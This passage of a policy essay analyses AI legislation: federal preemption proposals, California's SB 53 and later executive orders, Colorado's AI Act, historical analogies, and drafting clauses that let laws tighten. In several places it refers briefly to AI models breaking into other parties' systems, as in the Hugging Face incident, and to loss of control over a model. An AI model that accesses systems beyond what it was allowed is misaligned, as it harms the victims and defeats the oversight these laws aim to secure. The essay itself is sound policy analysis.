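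Congress could override state AI laws, which the executive branch can't do. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed doing so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 covers transparency and incident reporting, but lost its audit requirement. If courts took "new" to mean anything passed after the federal law, California could keep SB 53 but not strengthen it during those three years.

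On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, under which more protective state laws would survive. Somebody would then have to decide which law protects more. Suppose a state requires reports within 72 hours, but only of incidents that injure someone, while federal law allows 15 days and covers every break-in by a model. The state law is stricter on time and weaker on coverage. A drafter can avoid the comparison:

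> A state may enforce any duty that a developer can meet without breaching this Act.

A developer would then report a break-in within 72 hours if it injured someone and within 15 days otherwise. Companies would object that they might face 50 sets of state duties, which is the main argument for a single national rule. If legislators accept that argument, an expiry date on the override of state laws would limit the damage, but three years is a long time when a developer may replace its models within a year.

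Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) expects this to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but perhaps bring a federal standard. President Trump could veto such a standard, and an override would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Whether SB 53 became a stepping stone

California has moved quickly since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) describes a law Newsom signed in September, under which the state will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. This provides some of the missing verification, although the order mentions no duty on developers to hire a reviewer. The order also calls SB 53 a set of "baseline requirements". *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026)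 reports that the rules Newsom requested include a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he vetoed in 2024.

In November the state released its next steps towards mandatory standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). An executive order can make agencies draft rules, but the agencies need authority from a statute before they can fine a company for breaking those rules. That authority would have to come from the bills that legislators introduced on 7 December, including the moratorium on self-improving AI.

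This sequence fits the stepping-stone argument, but the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere explain much of it. Members of Congress, who had no frontier AI law to build on, also responded with proposals for bans and a new regulator. California got further in the same months, possibly because it had SB 53, because one party controls the state government, or because many of the companies are based there.

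Wiener's position has also hardened. In November he won a seat in Congress, where he wants mandatory audits, a kill switch and a strong federal regulator. He opposes broad preemption. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that his campaign received more than $3 million from a pro-regulation nonprofit that Anthropic helps to fund. Wiener rejects criticism of this support, saying the group backed him because of his record on AI legislation.

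### The claim that the veto cost two years

A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that signing SB 1047 would, very roughly, have sped up state AI policy by about two years. The dates give this some support. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols in 2025, a year before SB 53 required frameworks, and yearly audits from January 2026. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, so compulsory audits are delayed by at least two years.

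The state also lost something when late amendments narrowed SB 53's reporting duty, a change the San Francisco Public Press criticised at the time. Wiener's July 2025 announcement had still given loss of control over a model as an example of a reportable incident, without mentioning injury.

The estimate assumes that SB 1047 would have survived and worked. Opponents could have sued, persuaded legislators to postpone the duties, or used the law to win votes for a federal override. AEI's *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* also argues that slowing AI over hypothetical risks delays work such as drug discovery, and that research should come first. Two years is therefore a fair measure of the delay in the duties, but nobody can say how much safer an earlier start would have made people.

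### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first law of its kind in an American state, covered software that helps make important decisions about people, including decisions on jobs, loans and housing. Developers and users of such software had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. To make this broad duty less vague, the law presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it completed listed steps, such as a risk assessment.

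Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. In August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department also went to court. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the Act's duty of care never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) gives the replacement's starting date as 1 January 2027.

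Observers disagree about what remains of the law. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its effects on people. EPIC complains that the new law, which relies mainly on notices, drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Both descriptions can be accurate, but companies have a lighter duty than before because they no longer have to assess their software for bias.

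The argument over timing resumed when the attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October, 87 days before the law was due to start. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 more months after the final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and the Chamber replied that such a promise would not be binding. Technology and banking groups made similar requests, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still on hold because of xAI's lawsuit.

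Colorado is only partly comparable to frontier AI law. Its Act covered thousands of ordinary employers, lenders and landlords, so it made far more opponents than a law covering a handful of developers would. Its lesson about delay is more transferable. Legislators set the Act to take effect more than 20 months after it was signed, and opponents used that time to fight it. Something similar happened to SB 53's audits, which were planned for 2030.

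### Older cases

Other American laws have had longer to show whether a first step leads anywhere.

| First step | What it required | What followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal drug law, 1906 | Honest labels | Evidence of safety before sale, 1938 | 32 years |
| Federal drug law, 1938 | Evidence of safety before sale | Official approval before sale, 1962 | 24 years |
| California data breach law, in force 2003 | Telling people that someone had taken their data | Similar laws in all 50 states by 2018 | 15 years |
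| Federal spam law, 2003 | Letting recipients opt out | No major tightening | 23 years so far |

The drug laws are the best example of a modest rule growing into a strict one, but each step followed a disaster, first the poisonous elixir in 1937 and then thalidomide in 1961. The disasters created the pressure for reform. Because of the earlier laws, an agency with inspectors and files already existed, so Congress could give it more power instead of creating one. A frontier AI law might work the same way, although a country should not rely on a catastrophe to bring about stricter rules.

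The federal spam law is the clearest case of a modest rule becoming a ceiling on stricter ones. In September 2003 California passed a law that would have forbidden advertisers to email people without their consent. In December Congress passed a weaker law that let advertisers email anyone who had not opted out, and it overrode most of California's law before that law took effect. Congress never overrode the states' data breach laws, so states were free to copy and tighten one another's versions. However, the states mostly adopted the same kind of duty, so these laws are weaker evidence that disclosure leads to stricter rules on security.

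Psychologists have tested a small-scale version of the stepping-stone idea, that people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. A 1983 review of these experiments by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, including some in the opposite direction. Legislators bargaining over a bill differ so much from people answering a stranger's request that even a clear result would have been weak evidence about whether a modest rule leads to a stricter one.

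These cases show that weak rules don't always grow and strict ones don't always last. We can't use them to estimate the probability in the calculation above, because people remember laws that grew or collapsed, while histories rarely cover weak laws that stayed weak. Disasters, changes of government and lobbying also happened alongside the laws, so nobody can isolate the effect of the first step. The cases are a more reliable guide to drafting, because they show where attempts to tighten a law stalled.

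### Clauses that let a law tighten

A statute can require officials to review it every year or two. When such reviews fail, it is usually because officials write a report and nobody acts on it. SB 53's yearly review also omits the definition that caused the trouble in 2026. A stronger version makes the officials' recommendation take effect on a fixed date unless the legislature votes against it. Officials can still be late, as the Environmental Protection Agency often was with the eight-year reviews that followed the air-toxics reform.

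**Power to change definitions.** An agency that can amend the list of reportable incidents could have closed the Hugging Face gap without a new bill. But a later administration can use the same power to shorten the list, and companies will claim that any addition exceeds the statute, as the Chamber already argues about parts of Colorado's draft rules. One answer is a power that works in one direction:

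> The office may add events to the list of reportable incidents. Only the legislature may remove them.

The price is a list that grows longer and includes events that no longer matter.

Legislators can replace a fixed compute threshold with a formula, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. Officials then don't have to decide when to revise the number, which the European Commission has been slow to do. But if the largest run grows from 10^27 to 10^28 operations, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 10^27. A developer whose biggest model used 5 × 10^26 is then no longer covered, even though its model is no safer than before. A statute can prevent this by keeping a developer covered until it shows that its models lack specified dangerous capabilities.

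**Duties that start after an incident.** A law could require outside audits once any developer's model has broken into someone else's system. Lawmakers can agree to this more easily than to immediate audits, because those who doubt the danger expect no such break-in. The rule fails if its trigger depends on a disputed definition. Had audits depended on a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, the Hugging Face break-in would not have started them. If only the developer that reports an incident faces the new duty, developers have a reason not to report. The duty works better if it applies to every large developer and if a victim's complaint or a court's finding can trigger it, as well as a company's report.

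**Sunset clauses.** A law that expires after, say, four years forces legislators to look at it again. But it also means that opponents only have to block a vote, and the country could be left with no rule at all in the year it most needs one. A drafter can attach the expiry date to the concessions instead of the duties:

The limit of $1 million per violation rises to $10 million on 1 January 2029, unless the legislature provides otherwise.

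Developers who want to keep the lower limit would then have to persuade legislators to vote for it. They might succeed, or get the clause removed early, as opponents did with SB 53's audits. The date should therefore fall while the legislators who made the bargain are still in office.
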